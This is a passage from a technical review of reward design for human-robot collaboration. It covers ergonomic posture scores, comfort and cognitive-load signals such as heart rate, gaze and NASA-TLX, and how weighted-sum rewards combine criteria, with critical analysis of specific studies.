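The learner tended to settle on positions that were only locally best, so the researchers ran it repeatedly with a time cap and kept the best position it found. With a cap of two or five minutes, it reached the lowest posture score, 4. Bringing the box to the nearest reachable point gave scores between 5 and 7. Five people then reached for a virtual box while wearing headsets, and their REBA scores, taken from photographs, were lower with the optimised positions. The test used no physical robot, and the participants held no weight. The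 researchers also assumed the best neck score throughout, because a headset narrows the view and makes people turn their heads. The experiment therefore supports the optimised positions for the arms and trunk, but not for the neck or for a heavy box.

Martins and colleagues did use a physical robot, an industrial arm that lifted a long wooden board together with a person. Their reward treats pain differently from everything else. A painful move scores −100. A painless one scores

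$$R=0.15\,E_r+0.3\,Z+0.05\,X$$

where $E_r$ is 0 at a RULA level of 1 and falls by 50 with each further level, $Z$ rewards upward movement (100 for the longest step, 40 cm), and $X$ penalises repeated sideways moves. The researchers chose the weights by trial and error.

Four healthy adults took part, aged 22 to 48. None had a stiff elbow, and "pain" meant that motion sensors measured the elbow inside one of the two bands described earlier. For each person, the researchers trained two learners in simulation, a simple one that stores a value for every grid position and a neural network. All eight trained policies avoided the pain bands in simulation, but seven entered them on the real robot. The researchers suspected that this was caused by sensor errors and the simplified body model, which has only a shoulder and an elbow. Further training with the person removed the pain risk in every case,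 taking about 5 minutes on average for the network and about 11 for the simpler learner.

Posture didn't improve along with it. For three of the four people, the network's average RULA level was slightly higher after the extra training, for instance 2.39 compared with 2.19 before. The differences are small, but some worsening in posture would not be surprising, because a robot that has to keep an elbow out of two bands has fewer postures to choose from.

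Li and colleagues dropped the worksheet's bands. They choose a best posture $q^{opt}$, with the upper arm hanging down and the elbow bent, and penalise any other posture by its weighted distance from it, $\|w(q-q^{opt})\|$. In this *ergonomic field*, moving towards the best posture always lowers the penalty, and a designer can replace the single best posture with a region of acceptable ones. In their human experiments, they gave the elbow double weight. The field is convenient for planning, but it departs further from RULA than DULA does, since it penalises raising the arm 50° forward as much as moving it 50° back, while RULA gives 3 points for the first and 2 for the second.

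In drilling tests, the robot held a workpiece and guided three people from a starting posture to the drilling position. Compared with a direct path between the same two points, the field lowered their average ergonomic scores by 3.1%, 7.3% and 10.3%. When two people carried large objects with the robot, the score for each arm improved by 0.7% to 5.6%, and the smallest improvement is well within the variation between trials. The muscle recordings, which showed lower activity in most of the muscles measured, are better evidence because the planner was minimising the ergonomic score itself.

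*Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability* also accounts for *force manipulability*, which is how much force an arm can exert in each direction from a given posture, because a relaxed arm may be badly placed to hold up a box. The optimiser minimises the sum of three squared terms: the REBA-based score of the worse arm, the gap between each arm's force manipulability in the direction of the load and a reference value, and the distance from the posture the person chose. Three people carried objects of 3 to 4.5 kg with the robot in 30 trials. Average muscle activity fell by 17%, 37% and 39% after the robot moved them to the optimised posture.

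Those are large drops, though not every muscle benefited. In one trial, mean muscle activity fell from 0.205 to 0.131, while activity in one left-arm muscle rose from 0.135 to 0.203. The method also assumes that the trunk and legs stay in the same position, so its score would not account for a worker bending at the waist to reach a low tool.

### Average, worst moment or sum

Because a posture score describes a single instant of a handover that lasts several seconds, the designer also needs a rule for combining scores over time. The choice of rule can matter as much as the score itself. The examples below give the worker's REBA score during three hypothetical ways for the robot to hand over the tool.

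| Plan | Average | Worst moment | Sum over seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 seconds at 2, then 1 second at 10 | **2.8** | 10 | 28 |
| B: 10 seconds at 4 | 4 | **4** | 40 |
| C: 5 seconds at 5 | 5 | 5 | **25** |

Each rule leads to a different plan. Plan A has the lowest average because nine easy seconds offset one second of severe bending. The robot can also lower the average by adding time in easy postures. If it makes the worker stand at a score of 1 for ten more seconds, plan A's average drops to 1.9 without any benefit to the worker's back.

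Martins and colleagues met this problem in practice. Lifting the board inevitably raises the ergonomic risk, and the learner could lower the long-run average by moving the board sideways, so the reward includes the term $X$. Their pain measure averages a yes-or-no signal over each move, but the printed reward covers only averages of exactly 0 and exactly 1, so a move that hurts for part of the way has no defined score. The software presumably treats such a move as painful, and a designer should state that rule explicitly.

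The worst-moment rule chooses B, and easier moments can't lower the score, but the rule ignores repetition. A worker who reaches this way once gets the same score as one who does it 400 times in a shift. The rule also rewards the robot only for reducing the peak. *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability* applies the same rule across the body by scoring only the worse arm, so the better arm can deteriorate without affecting the score until it becomes the worse one.

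Summing the scores accounts for repetition and favours C. Its weakness is that REBA never goes below 1, so every extra second adds to the penalty even in a perfect posture, and the robot learns to hurry. The unit being summed also matters. In the reward used by Martins and colleagues, each move is penalised once for its average posture, however long the move is. Raising the board 40 cm at a RULA level of 2 incurs a penalty of 7.5 points in one move and 60 points in eight moves of 5 cm, while the reward for height is 30 either way. This favours large steps for a reason unrelated to the person's arms, and may partly explain why the network, which could take longer steps, finished in fewer of them.

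Summing or averaging REBA scores also treats an increase from 2 to 3 as being as harmful as an increase from 9 to 10. The REBA worksheet ranks postures by risk, but nothing in it implies that these increases are equally harmful.

A reasonable compromise is to forbid any posture that scores above a ceiling, then sum only the amount by which scores exceed an acceptable level. A ceiling of 7 rules out plan A. With an acceptable level of 3, plans B and C both total 10, so the worker can choose between a slower handover and a slightly deeper reach. Seconds at or below the acceptable level add nothing to the total and can't offset bad ones. Totalling over the shift also accounts for repetition, although a low total can still come from holding one posture for hours, when varying it might be healthier.

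How far ahead the robot plans also matters. In *Planning Ergonomic Sequences of Actions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot plans how to hand a person the parts of a toolbox to screw together, with an approximation of REBA as its cost function. Planning the whole sequence gave better ergonomics than optimising each action independently. The most comfortable place to receive the first part may leave the worker badly placed to attach the second, and a reward that scores each handover separately can't account for that.

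## Turning comfort and cognitive load into numbers

A worker can take the 3 kg tool in a good posture and still flinch because the robot's arm came in too fast, and joint angles don't capture that discomfort. *Comfort* is how pleasant and safe the interaction feels to the person, and *cognitive load* is the mental effort the task demands. Designers can't observe either one directly, so they have to ask the person or infer it from the person's body and behaviour.

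Comfort and cognitive load can also vary independently. A worker may trust the robot completely but struggle to predict which tool is coming next, or may feel uneasy throughout a task that takes no mental effort. Most of the available signals respond to both comfort and load.

### Asking the person

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls it the de facto method for asking people how hard a task was. After the task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings. In the original procedure, the person picks the item in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times the person picks it.

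Suppose the worker rates the six items, in that order, at 60, 20, 70, 30, 40 and 50 out of 100, and picks them 4, 1, 5, 1, 2 and 2 times. The score is

$$\frac{4(60)+1(20)+5(70)+1(30)+2(40)+2(50)}{15}\approx 55$$

A plain average would give 45. The performance item runs from good to poor, so a high score means poor performance, and it's easy to code it backwards.

For reward design, the six ratings are more useful than the total. If the robot removed all the physical demand in this example but raised time pressure from 70 to 74, the total would stay the same. The questionnaire doesn't measure whether the person felt safe, so a low total is weak evidence of comfort. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (HRI Scale Database, 2025) rates the questionnaire at only 38% against the database's guidelines for developing scales. That figure reflects how the scale was built and checked, not the share of its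 scores that are correct.

Short questionnaires can work for tasks that involve physical contact. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot arm touched the arm or lower abdomen of 11 people without mobility limitations. After each trial, they rated mental demand, hurriedness and irritation from 1 to 5. Giving the robot feedback through descriptions scored significantly better on all three ratings than giving it through magnitudes, and ten of the 11 people preferred descriptions.

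But each of those answers covered a whole trial. A robot that needs a score for every three-second handover would have to interrupt the worker constantly, and answering also takes mental effort.

### Reading the body and behaviour

Signals that can be measured without asking the person anything are therefore attractive. *Breathe with Me* (2025) describes the optimistic case, in which a robot continuously monitors a person's body, infers their stress, workload or trust, and adjusts its motion in real time. The table compares the main candidate signals to a questionnaire. The delays listed are approximate.

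| Evidence | Delay | Noise | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Until the task ends | Memory, and different uses of the same scale | Mood, politeness, how the last trial went |
| Brain activity | Under a second for a reaction to an event, several seconds for load | High, because the signal at the scalp is faint | Blinks, jaw and neck muscles, head movement |
| Heart rate | A few seconds, plus the averaging time | Moderate | Physical work, breathing, caffeine |
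| Skin conductance | 1–3 seconds for one response, minutes for the general level | Moderate, worse with loose electrodes | Heat, hand movement |
| Pupil size | About a second | Low in steady light | Brightness, distance of the object in view |
| Reaction time | One value per handover | High from one trial to the next | Practice, tiredness, a habit of waiting |
| Gaze | A fraction of a second | Low with eye tracking, higher if inferred from the head | Anything else worth looking at |
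| Distance kept | A fraction of a second | Low | Arm length, furniture, a fixed chair |

According to *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025), earlier studies found that higher cognitive load widens the pupils, reduces blinking and makes skin-conductance responses more frequent. Slow theta brain rhythms also strengthen at the front of the head, while alpha rhythms weaken further back. These are average tendencies, but a signal used as a reward must correctly rank one handover above another for the particular person the robot is helping.

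Brain recordings come closest to measuring a reaction as it happens. *Enhancing Robot Behavior with EEG, Reinforcement Learning and Beyond* (2024) reviews work in which the reward came from the brain's response to seeing a mistake. In one scheme, the robot received a small positive reward when a classifier detected no such response and a negative reward when it detected one. The classifier's training set contained about 18,000 instances of brain signals, which is a lot of data to collect before a robot can start helping someone. The method may also miss motions that a person dislikes but doesn't regard as mistakes.

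Brain signals and questionnaires don't always agree. *Asking Questions the Right Way*, a 2026 study of software for writing prompts, compared a brain-rhythm ratio with the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. All four participants reported less workload with the new software, but those with the largest drops in the brain measure tended to report the smallest drops on the questionnaire. Four people are far too few to establish a pattern (p = 0.18). Still, the disagreement makes sense, because the recording tracks effort from moment to moment, while participants judge the whole task afterwards on the questionnaire.

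*SensHRPS* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which ten people talked to an experimenter from distances between 2 m and 0.5 m. Eye-tracking measures predicted their comfort better than heart rate or skin conductance did. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. However, the researchers counted any rating below 10 out of 10 as uncomfortable, and the participants were standing near a human rather than a robot.

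### A robot that follows the worker's heartbeat

Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Trajectory Adaptation to Optimise the Trade-off between Human Cognitive Ergonomics*, used heart rate to choose how fast and how smoothly a factory arm moved. Smoothness here means low *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Earlier studies had linked low-jerk motion to greater comfort in people working nearby. The planner tried to minimise two quantities:

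$$T=\text{total time},\qquad J=\sum_j\int_0^T \dddot{q}_j(t)^2\,dt$$

where $q_j$ is the angle of the robot's joint $j$. Limits on each joint's speed, acceleration and jerk applied throughout. Because a faster motion needs more jerk, no single trajectory minimises both quantities. The researchers computed a range of trajectories that could not be made faster without becoming jerkier, and kept 15 of them, from the smoothest to the fastest.

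The system then chose among the 15 settings based on the worker's heartbeat, which a chest strap measured. Every 30 seconds, it averaged the interval between beats. If the interval had shortened by more than 0.02 seconds and was below the worker's resting value, the robot switched to a smoother, slower setting. If the interval had lengthened and the worker was outside the range treated as stress, the robot switched to a faster one. For someone with a pulse of 75, a change of 0.02 seconds is only about two beats a minute.

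These rules are biased towards speed. As printed, lengthening an interval by 0.05 seconds can speed the robot up by five settings, while shortening it by the same amount slows the robot by two. Any lengthening counts, but a shortening of 0.02 seconds or less has no effect. Random variation in a steady pulse would therefore speed the robot up over time, until a separate check for accumulated stress took effect.

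Twelve healthy volunteers tested the system by working with the robot to fill boxes. They read codes inside each box, picked the matching objects from a shelf and placed two where the robot could collect them. They put a third object in the box themselves, then closed it. Each person worked for ten minutes with each kind of motion, in random order.

| Robot's motion | Boxes per minute | Errors per box |
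|---|---|---|
| Always fastest | 1.275 | 0.537 |
| Always smoothest | 0.300 | 0.028 |
| Adjusted to the heartbeat | 1.025 | 0.196 |

With the adjusted motion, people completed about 20% fewer boxes than with the fastest motion and made about 63% fewer errors per box. Their hearts also beat more slowly. The reported p-value is the lowest a two-sided test of this kind can give for twelve people, so the difference must have gone the same way for all of them. Heart rate did not differ significantly between the adjusted and the smoothest motion (p = 0.064), but with so few people that doesn't show the two were equally relaxing.

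It is less clear that the robot was responding to mental strain. People handled more than four times as many boxes at the fastest setting as at the smoothest, and reaching and carrying also raise the pulse. The researchers judged the final workload by the same heart signal that guided the robot and had no questionnaire to check it against. Some errors were also failures to place an object before the robot came for it, which a faster robot makes more likely even if the worker is calm.

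The experiment had no condition in which the robot kept to one moderate speed. Such a robot might have produced nearly as many boxes with as few errors, without measuring heart rate. The results are therefore stronger evidence for avoiding very slow and very fast speeds than for adjusting speed to heart rate.

### Twelve ways to hand over a mug

In their next study, the group measured behaviour instead of the heart signal and put that measure directly into a reward. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) had a robot hand a mug to a seated person, who placed it under a coffee machine. "Coefficiency" is a term from cognitive science for choosing actions that suit a pair as a whole instead of one partner. The researchers worried that a robot optimised only for the person's physical ease might make long,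 strange movements that the person found unpleasant.

The reward is the average of three scores, each running from 0 to 1, with higher values better:

$$R=\tfrac13\,(M+P+E)$$

The mental score $M$ combines reaction time and attention:

$$M=\tfrac12\big[(1-\tau)+A\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the time from the start of the robot's motion to the start of the person's, divided by the duration of the robot's motion. $A$ is the person's average attention to the mug, where attention is 1 when they face it and falls to 0 as they turn away. A motion-capture suit measured head direction, so $A$ doesn't change when the person moves only their eyes. The posture score $P$ applies the joint-range formula to the right wrist and elbow and takes the value at the worst moment. The energy score $E$ is 1 minus the ratio of the robot's energy use to that of the most energy-intensive trajectory.

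Some research supports both halves of $M$. People take longer to begin movements that need more planning, and discomfort uses mental resources that would otherwise keep attention on the task. In an earlier study of people interacting with a robot, attention and synchrony with its motion were the two best predictors of a favourable rating.

However, dividing by the duration of the robot's motion gives slower motions a better mental score even when the person does nothing differently. If a person always reaches for the mug after 1.5 seconds, $\tau$ is 0.30 for a 5-second motion and 0.19 for an 8-second one.

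The robot could turn the mug's handle to three angles, stop 30 or 45 cm from the person, and take 5 or 8 seconds. That makes 12 combinations. To choose among them, it used a *bandit algorithm*, named after slot machines, which has to find the best-paying option while paying for every try. The algorithm tried each combination once. After that, it added a bonus to each combination's average reward and picked the highest total. The researchers used a formula that also estimates how noisy each combination's rewards are, but within 50 handovers that part never takes effect, and the rule reduces to

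$$Q(a)=\hat\mu(a)+0.05\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average reward of combination $a$, $t$ is the number of handovers so far and $N(a)$ is how often the robot has tried $a$. Suppose that after 30 handovers one combination averages 0.70 over ten tries and another averages 0.68 over two. Their totals are about 0.73 and 0.75, so the robot tries the less familiar one again. The bonus shrinks with each try, and the robot gradually settles on what has scored best.

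Twelve healthy people who had never worked with a robot arm each did 50 handovers. The median reward was 10.6% higher with the combination the robot had settled on than in all the other handovers. The two human scores together also improved significantly. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the robot had chosen that combination for scoring well on some of the same handovers.

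A higher reward meant a better handover only if it brought the robot closer to what people wanted. Afterwards, each person stated the angle, distance and speed they found most comfortable. The robot had settled on the preferred angle for 7 of the 12 people, the preferred distance for 9 and the preferred speed for 9. It took an average of about 21 handovers, or seven minutes, for at least two of the three settings to converge on the stated preferences.

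On average, random guessing would match 4 people on angle, 6 on distance and 6 on speed. For each setting separately, it would do at least as well as the robot about 7% of the time. With only twelve people, the matches are encouraging but weak evidence. The timing of the question may also have increased the matches, since participants had just done many handovers at the settings the robot favoured and could have grown used to them. More worryingly, the reward was only 4.6% higher on average at people's own preferred settings (p = 0.07). If $R$ tracked comfort closely, that gap should have been easier to see.

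On average, participants rated their agreement at 4.17 out of 5 that they had felt as comfortable as with another human, and at 3.58 that the robot's final way of moving met their preferences. The study had no comparison group using a robot that didn't adapt, so these ratings can't be credited to the learning. The self-reports also had problems. One participant complained that the robot hadn't made the mug easier to grasp, even though it had settled on the angle he said he preferred.

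### Two people the score got wrong

The researchers expected people to look away from the mug when the robot's behaviour was annoying or hard to follow. This assumption failed for two participants, in different ways.

Participant 12 forced herself to concentrate and performed the task the same way every time, even when the settings were far from those she preferred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her mental score was 0.95 and her posture score 0.60 in every handover. A combination of settings with an energy score of 0.5 then earns a reward of 0.68, and one with an energy score of 0.8 earns 0.78. The difference comes only from the robot's electricity use. The robot learned the settings that used the least electricity, and because her steady attention kept the reward high, there was no sign that those settings didn't suit her.

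Participant 2 behaved in the opposite way to what the reward assumed:

1. The robot made a motion that was easy for him to read and predict.
2. He became distracted and started reaching later, perhaps because he already knew where the mug would end up.
3. His attention $A$ fell and his relative reaction time $\tau$ rose, so the mental score dropped.
4. The algorithm lowered its estimate for that combination and tended to choose others.

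Suppose he began 3 seconds into a 5-second motion that suited him, with an attention of 0.5. His mental score would be 0.45. If an awkward motion made him start after 1.5 seconds with an attention of 0.9, his score would be 0.80. The awkward motion would gain about 0.12 in the total reward, more than the exploration bonus in the earlier example. More handovers would only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong motion.

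Attention failed here because it has at least two causes. People watch a robot when they are engaged in a smooth exchange, but also when they don't trust it. A worker who looks away from the arm bringing the 3 kg tool may be annoyed, or may be confident that the tool will arrive in the usual place. Confidence should become the more common reason with regular use, so a reward based on attention could get worse as the worker gets used to the robot.

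### Would more signals solve it?

Lagomarsino and colleagues suggest adding more variables to the reward, which might well have helped participant 2. If his pulse slowed during the motions he could predict, a heart-rate term could have outweighed the effect of his wandering attention. It's harder to say what would have helped participant 12, since the effort of concentrating might have raised her pulse equally in every handover, and the score would then have varied as little as before.

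Some work on comfort-based learning does not measure comfort. In *Adaptive Robot Behavior Based on Human Comfort Using Reinforcement Learning*, Gonzalez-Santocildes, Vazquez and Eguiluz (2024) trained a simulated arm to move balls between tables near a virtual person. The researchers entered a comfort level from 1 to 10 by hand, and the reward set a larger preferred distance for lower levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the average distance from the person fell by about 25% and the number of steps by about 12%. The printed formula would reward crowding, because it subtracts a comfort term that is already negative when the robot is too close, but the results suggest that the software has the sign right. The experiment shows that a robot can act on a comfort level it is given, but obtaining that level is the harder problem.

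González-Santocildes (2026), in *Aprendizaje por Refuerzo en Robótica Colaborativa*, then looked for that missing number in 50 adults aged 18 to 65. Each sat near a real robot arm that didn't touch them, while an armband recorded their pulse and cameras recorded their face and posture. The arm followed a near path that came within 22 cm of them, a far path that stayed at least 45 cm away, and a third path that was near and 67% faster.

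On average, pulse rose more on the near path than on the far one, but its correlation with reported comfort was only −0.35 on the near path and −0.14 on the far one. Differences in pulse accounted for about 12% and 2% of the variance in reported comfort. In one group of 11 people, pulse rose by an average of 5 beats a minute on the fast path, yet they still reported high comfort. In the most reactive group, it rose by 6.1 beats on the slow near path and only 2.6 on the fast one. The fast path always came last, so those people may have got used to the robot.

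The extra signals were inconclusive. Facial expressions varied so little that the thesis dropped them as a main indicator. In interviews, several participants said they deliberately kept still, and some tried to appear comfortable and safe, much as participant 12 had forced herself to concentrate. González-Santocildes concludes that designers should prioritize objective measures such as pulse. But a weak correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because it can't show whether the questionnaire or the pulse was the inaccurate measure. Someone whose heart races while they report feeling fine may be hiding discomfort or may be enjoying themselves.

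*Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (Chen, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports a test of signals recorded during physical contact with a robot. Twelve healthy students gripped a tool on a robot arm and guided it along a path on a corrugated board while the robot controlled the pressure. They repeated the task in 18 combinations of temperature, noise and light while sensors recorded their skin conductance, muscle activity and pupil size.

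Although the robot's control method stayed the same, skin conductance was much lower at 18°C than at 24°C or 30°C (p < 0.001). Muscle effort, tracing accuracy, completion time and the pupil-based measure of cognitive load did not change significantly with temperature. Chen and colleagues interpret this as people working harder internally to keep up their performance in the heat. A simpler explanation is that warm people sweat, and sweat conducts electricity. Each temperature was also tested on a different day, so differences between visits, such as how the electrodes sat on the skin, could have contributed.

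A robot that treated a rise in skin conductance as a sign of discomfort with its own behaviour would slow down whenever someone turned up the heating. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) calls skin conductance a reliable proxy for arousal, the body's general state of alertness. That may be true, but a reward also has to account for what caused the arousal.

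The pupil measure was more robust. It separates fast changes in pupil size from slow ones, partly to reduce the effect of lighting, and it didn't change significantly between 200 and 1,000 lux. To be useful here, it must also change when the robot becomes harder to work with. The experiment never varied the robot, and the comfort ratings covered only temperature, light and noise, so the study can't show that any of these sensors would detect an uncomfortable handover.

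Adding signals helps when their errors have different causes. Room temperature disturbs skin conductance but not reaction time, for example, and a thermometer can detect the problem. Adding signals helps much less when one cause affects several of them, as when a person determined to seem calm controls their gaze, movement and questionnaire answers. Each added signal also needs a weight, and a model fitted to the average person can still give that weight the wrong sign for someone like participant 2.

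A designer can check for both failures before any learning starts. The worker tries a few handovers and says which they liked and disliked, and the designer checks whether the proposed score ranks them the same way. If the score is about the same for all of them, as with participant 12, it contains no information about this worker's comfort, and the robot should use the settings the worker asked for. If the score ranks the disliked handovers above the liked ones, that is a reason to leave the signal out of the reward. The designer should repeat the check after some weeks of use, because a worker who at first watched every move of the arm may have stopped looking at it.

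## Adding the criteria into one score

The designer of the tool handover now has a time in seconds, an ergonomic score and some estimate of how calm the worker is. These have to be combined into one number, called a *scalar reward*, so that the optimiser can rank two handovers even when one is quicker and the other is easier on the shoulder. Most designers rescale each criterion and add up the results.

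### Putting seconds and posture on one scale

Adding seconds to REBA points would produce a meaningless total. *Normalisation* converts each criterion to a common scale, usually from 0 to 1. For a handover that takes $T$ seconds, the designer chooses a best and a worst time and calculates

$$s=\frac{T_{\text{worst}}-T}{T_{\text{worst}}-T_{\text{best}}}$$

If the best time is 3 seconds and the worst is 13, a handover of 7.5 seconds scores 0.55. The formula also reverses the scale, so that 1 is best. REBA scores need the same reversal.

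Here are invented scores for three new handover plans.

| Plan | Time | Speed | Posture | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast | 3 s | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B: middling | 7.5 s | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C: gentle | 11 s | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$R=w_1 s_{\text{speed}}+w_2 s_{\text{posture}}+w_3 s_{\text{calm}}$$

The weights are never negative and usually add up to 1. With equal weights, C scores highest at 0.63, compared with 0.53 for A and 0.52 for B. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores highest at 0.72, compared with 0.53 for B and 0.46 for C.

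Few workers could say whether speed should have a weight of 0.6, but they can judge the trade-off it implies. Saving one second, which is a tenth of the range, adds 0.06 to the total, and losing 0.3 on posture subtracts 0.06. The robot will therefore accept a posture that is worse by nearly a third of the scale to save one second, and the designer can ask the worker whether that is a fair trade. The same arithmetic works on published rewards. In the board-lifting reward of Martins and colleagues, one RULA level subtracts as much as 10 cm of lift adds.

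### The plan that no weights can choose

Plan B is *Pareto-optimal* among the three, meaning that neither of the others beats it on one criterion without doing worse on another. Its lowest score on any criterion is 0.45, compared with 0.2 for both A and C. A worker who dislikes both frights and long waits could reasonably want B, but no set of weights gives it the highest total score.

To see why, take the average of A and C on each criterion, which gives 0.6, 0.65 and 0.5. Each of these is higher than B's score, so the weighted total of the average is higher than B's total too, whatever the weights. But that total is just the average of A's total and C's total, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. In symbols, with $w\cdot A$ for the weighted total of plan A,

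$$w\cdot B \;<\; \tfrac12\,(w\cdot A+w\cdot C)\;\le\;\max(w\cdot A,\;w\cdot C)$$

At least one of A and C therefore always beats B.

If the robot alternates between A and C, the worker never receives the average of the two. Half the handovers frighten the worker and the other half involve a long wait. This alternation still gets a higher sum than using B every time. Other rules, such as ranking each plan by its worst score, choose B.

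Adjusting the weights more finely doesn't help. Suppose the designer keeps the weights for posture and calm equal and slowly raises the one for speed. The robot still chooses C at 0.40 but switches to A at 0.42, which shortens the handover from 11 seconds to 3. No weights make it choose B, so a designer who saw B in a demonstration and liked it could spend days looking for weights that produce it.

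Some middle plans can win. If B scored 0.65, 0.7 and 0.55, it would beat the average of A and C on every criterion, and with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 it would have the highest total, 0.64, against 0.59 for C and 0.58 for A. Before tuning the weights, it's therefore worth checking whether a mixture of two other plans beats the plan the worker likes.

### The range is part of the weight

The choice of 13 seconds as the worst time affects the result as much as the weights do. Suppose the designer takes the range from recorded trials, and in one trial the gripper jams and the worker waits 33 seconds. The range for time now runs from 3 to 33 seconds. A still scores 1 for speed, but C's score rises from 0.2 to 0.73. C now beats A by 0.78 to 0.72 with the weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 that favoured A before.

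The effect of one second on the score is the weight divided by the width of the range, so it has dropped from $0.6/10=0.06$ to $0.6/30=0.02$, even though the plans and weights have not changed. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the robot's priorities from a weight published without its range.

Software may also cut off scores that fall outside the range. With equal weights and a range of 3 to 10 seconds, C's 11 seconds gives a speed score of −0.14. If the program keeps the negative score, A wins by 0.53 to 0.52. If it replaces that score with 0, C wins with 0.57. The cut-off also removes any reason to avoid very long waits, because 11 and 60 seconds score the same.

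It seems better to choose ends of the scale that mean something to the worker and then keep them fixed. The best time could be the shortest that still lets the worker take the tool comfortably, and the worst could be the wait after which they would get up and fetch it themselves.

Cut-offs can apply to the total as well. For their real-world dressing data, Hao and colleagues added a learned score for dressing progress to 0.1 times a force penalty, and limited the result to between −1 and 1. The penalty grows with the square of the force, so doubling the force quadruples it, while gentle contact adds little. If the normalised penalty never exceeds 1, force can change the total by at most 0.1, or 5% of its range. In their human trials, the researchers also stopped the robot at 18 newtons. Without a separate safeguard like this, such a small share for force would be worrying.

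### The Assistive Gym reward in full

Erickson and colleagues combine the criteria without normalising them. At each step, the reward is

$$r(s)=r_R(s)-\sum_{i=1}^{7}\alpha_i\,\omega_i\,C_i(s)$$

where $r_R$ is the reward for the task, $C_i$ is the size of penalty $i$ in the current state $s$, and $\omega_i$ is its weight. The switch $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the penalty applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't.

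| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the gripper | 0.25 |
| Force away from the target | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 N near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1.0 |
| Force from clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from large tools | 0.01 |

The task reward is also a weighted sum. For feeding, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) lists a penalty for the distance between spoon and target, a penalty for large joint movements, and a term for food that lands in the mouth or on the floor. Other projects have adopted the method of adding the task reward and the preference reward at every step, including *DynaMITE-RL* (2024), which extends the itch-scratching task.

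Each weight multiplies a raw quantity, so a criterion's influence on the score depends on its units as well as its weight. Spilling food has a hundred times the weight of pressing in the wrong place but does not necessarily matter a hundred times more. The speed penalty adds the speeds of the left and right grippers, and for a one-armed robot it counts the same gripper twice. If speed is in metres per second, moving at 0.2 m/s incurs a penalty of $0.25\times(0.2+0.2)=0.1$ per step. If force is in newtons, pressing with 10 newtons in the wrong place also incurs a penalty of $0.01\times10=0.1$. The score would then penalise moving at a gentle pace as much as pressing on someone's cheek with roughly the weight of a litre of water.

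Those units are a guess, because the paper gives none for either term and leaves the full equations to the source code. Anyone who reuses the weights should check the units there, along with the formula for the penalty on high forces. At 11 newtons, the penalty is 0.55 per step if the formula counts the whole force once it passes 10 newtons, but 0.05 if it counts only the excess.

The speed penalty has a further problem that shows up only over a whole movement. Suppose a one-armed robot moves a spoon half a metre:

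- At 0.1 m/s, the movement takes 5 seconds, or 50 steps, and each step costs 0.05. The total is 2.5.
- At 0.5 m/s, it takes 1 second, or 10 steps, and each step costs 0.25. The total is again 2.5.

The penalty depends on how far the gripper travels, not how fast it moves, apart from a small effect of discounting. The feeding reward also subtracts points at every step for distance from the mouth, so a spoon that arrives early loses fewer points. As printed, the reward gives the robot an incentive to hurry and almost no incentive to slow down, although the penalty was included because people may prefer slow motion. Squaring the speed would fix this, because the penalty for the faster movement would then be five times as large as for the slower one.

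### Different weights for different people

All the simulated people in *Assistive Gym* share one set of weights for the criteria. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) uses the same simulator but gives its simulated users different weights.

| Simulated user | Misplaced force | High force | Spilled food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 0, the original weights | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
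| Setting 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Setting 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Setting 3 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Setting 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 |

The relative penalties for spills and force vary widely between settings. One unit of spilled food carries the same penalty as 0.2 units of high force in setting 2 and as 2,000 units in setting 4. Setting 3, which represents someone with few demands, is setting 0 with every weight divided by ten. The trade-off between spills and force is therefore the same as in setting 0, but both matter less compared with getting the task done.

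Weights can also easily misrepresent a user's preferences. Qin and colleagues describe setting 4 as suited to users who are insensitive to force but hate spills. The weight for high force fits that description, but the weight for misplaced force does not, because it is ten times the original.

Their results show that a total score can hide a large difference in one of its terms. In simulated feeding, they compared a robot trained on the person's whole reward with one trained on the task reward alone. The person's average total was only 6% lower with the second robot (109 compared with 116), but the average spill penalty was more than six times as large (2.67 compared with 0.41). Points for finishing the meal make up most of the total, so a reviewer who looked only at the total could easily miss the extra food on the person's face. Recording each term separately is easy and avoids this.

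Penalties that are too heavy, by contrast, can keep a robot from learning the task. In the arm-lifting task, Erickson and colleagues found it difficult to train robots to perform the lift while respecting the person's preferences, and all four robots averaged a negative reward. If the penalties are heavy enough, a robot earns the most reward by never handing over the tool. Qin and colleagues reduced the problem by introducing their estimate of the person's preferences only after the robot reached a certain success rate. The weights then depend on the stage of training, so the final weights alone don't describe the reward used to train the robot.

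### Giving preferences a fixed share

*Assistax* handles the balance between task and preferences differently. It sets aside a budget $B$ for preferences and divides it among speed, force and efficient movement in proportion to their weights:

$$\eta=\frac{B}{w_s+w_f+w_a}$$

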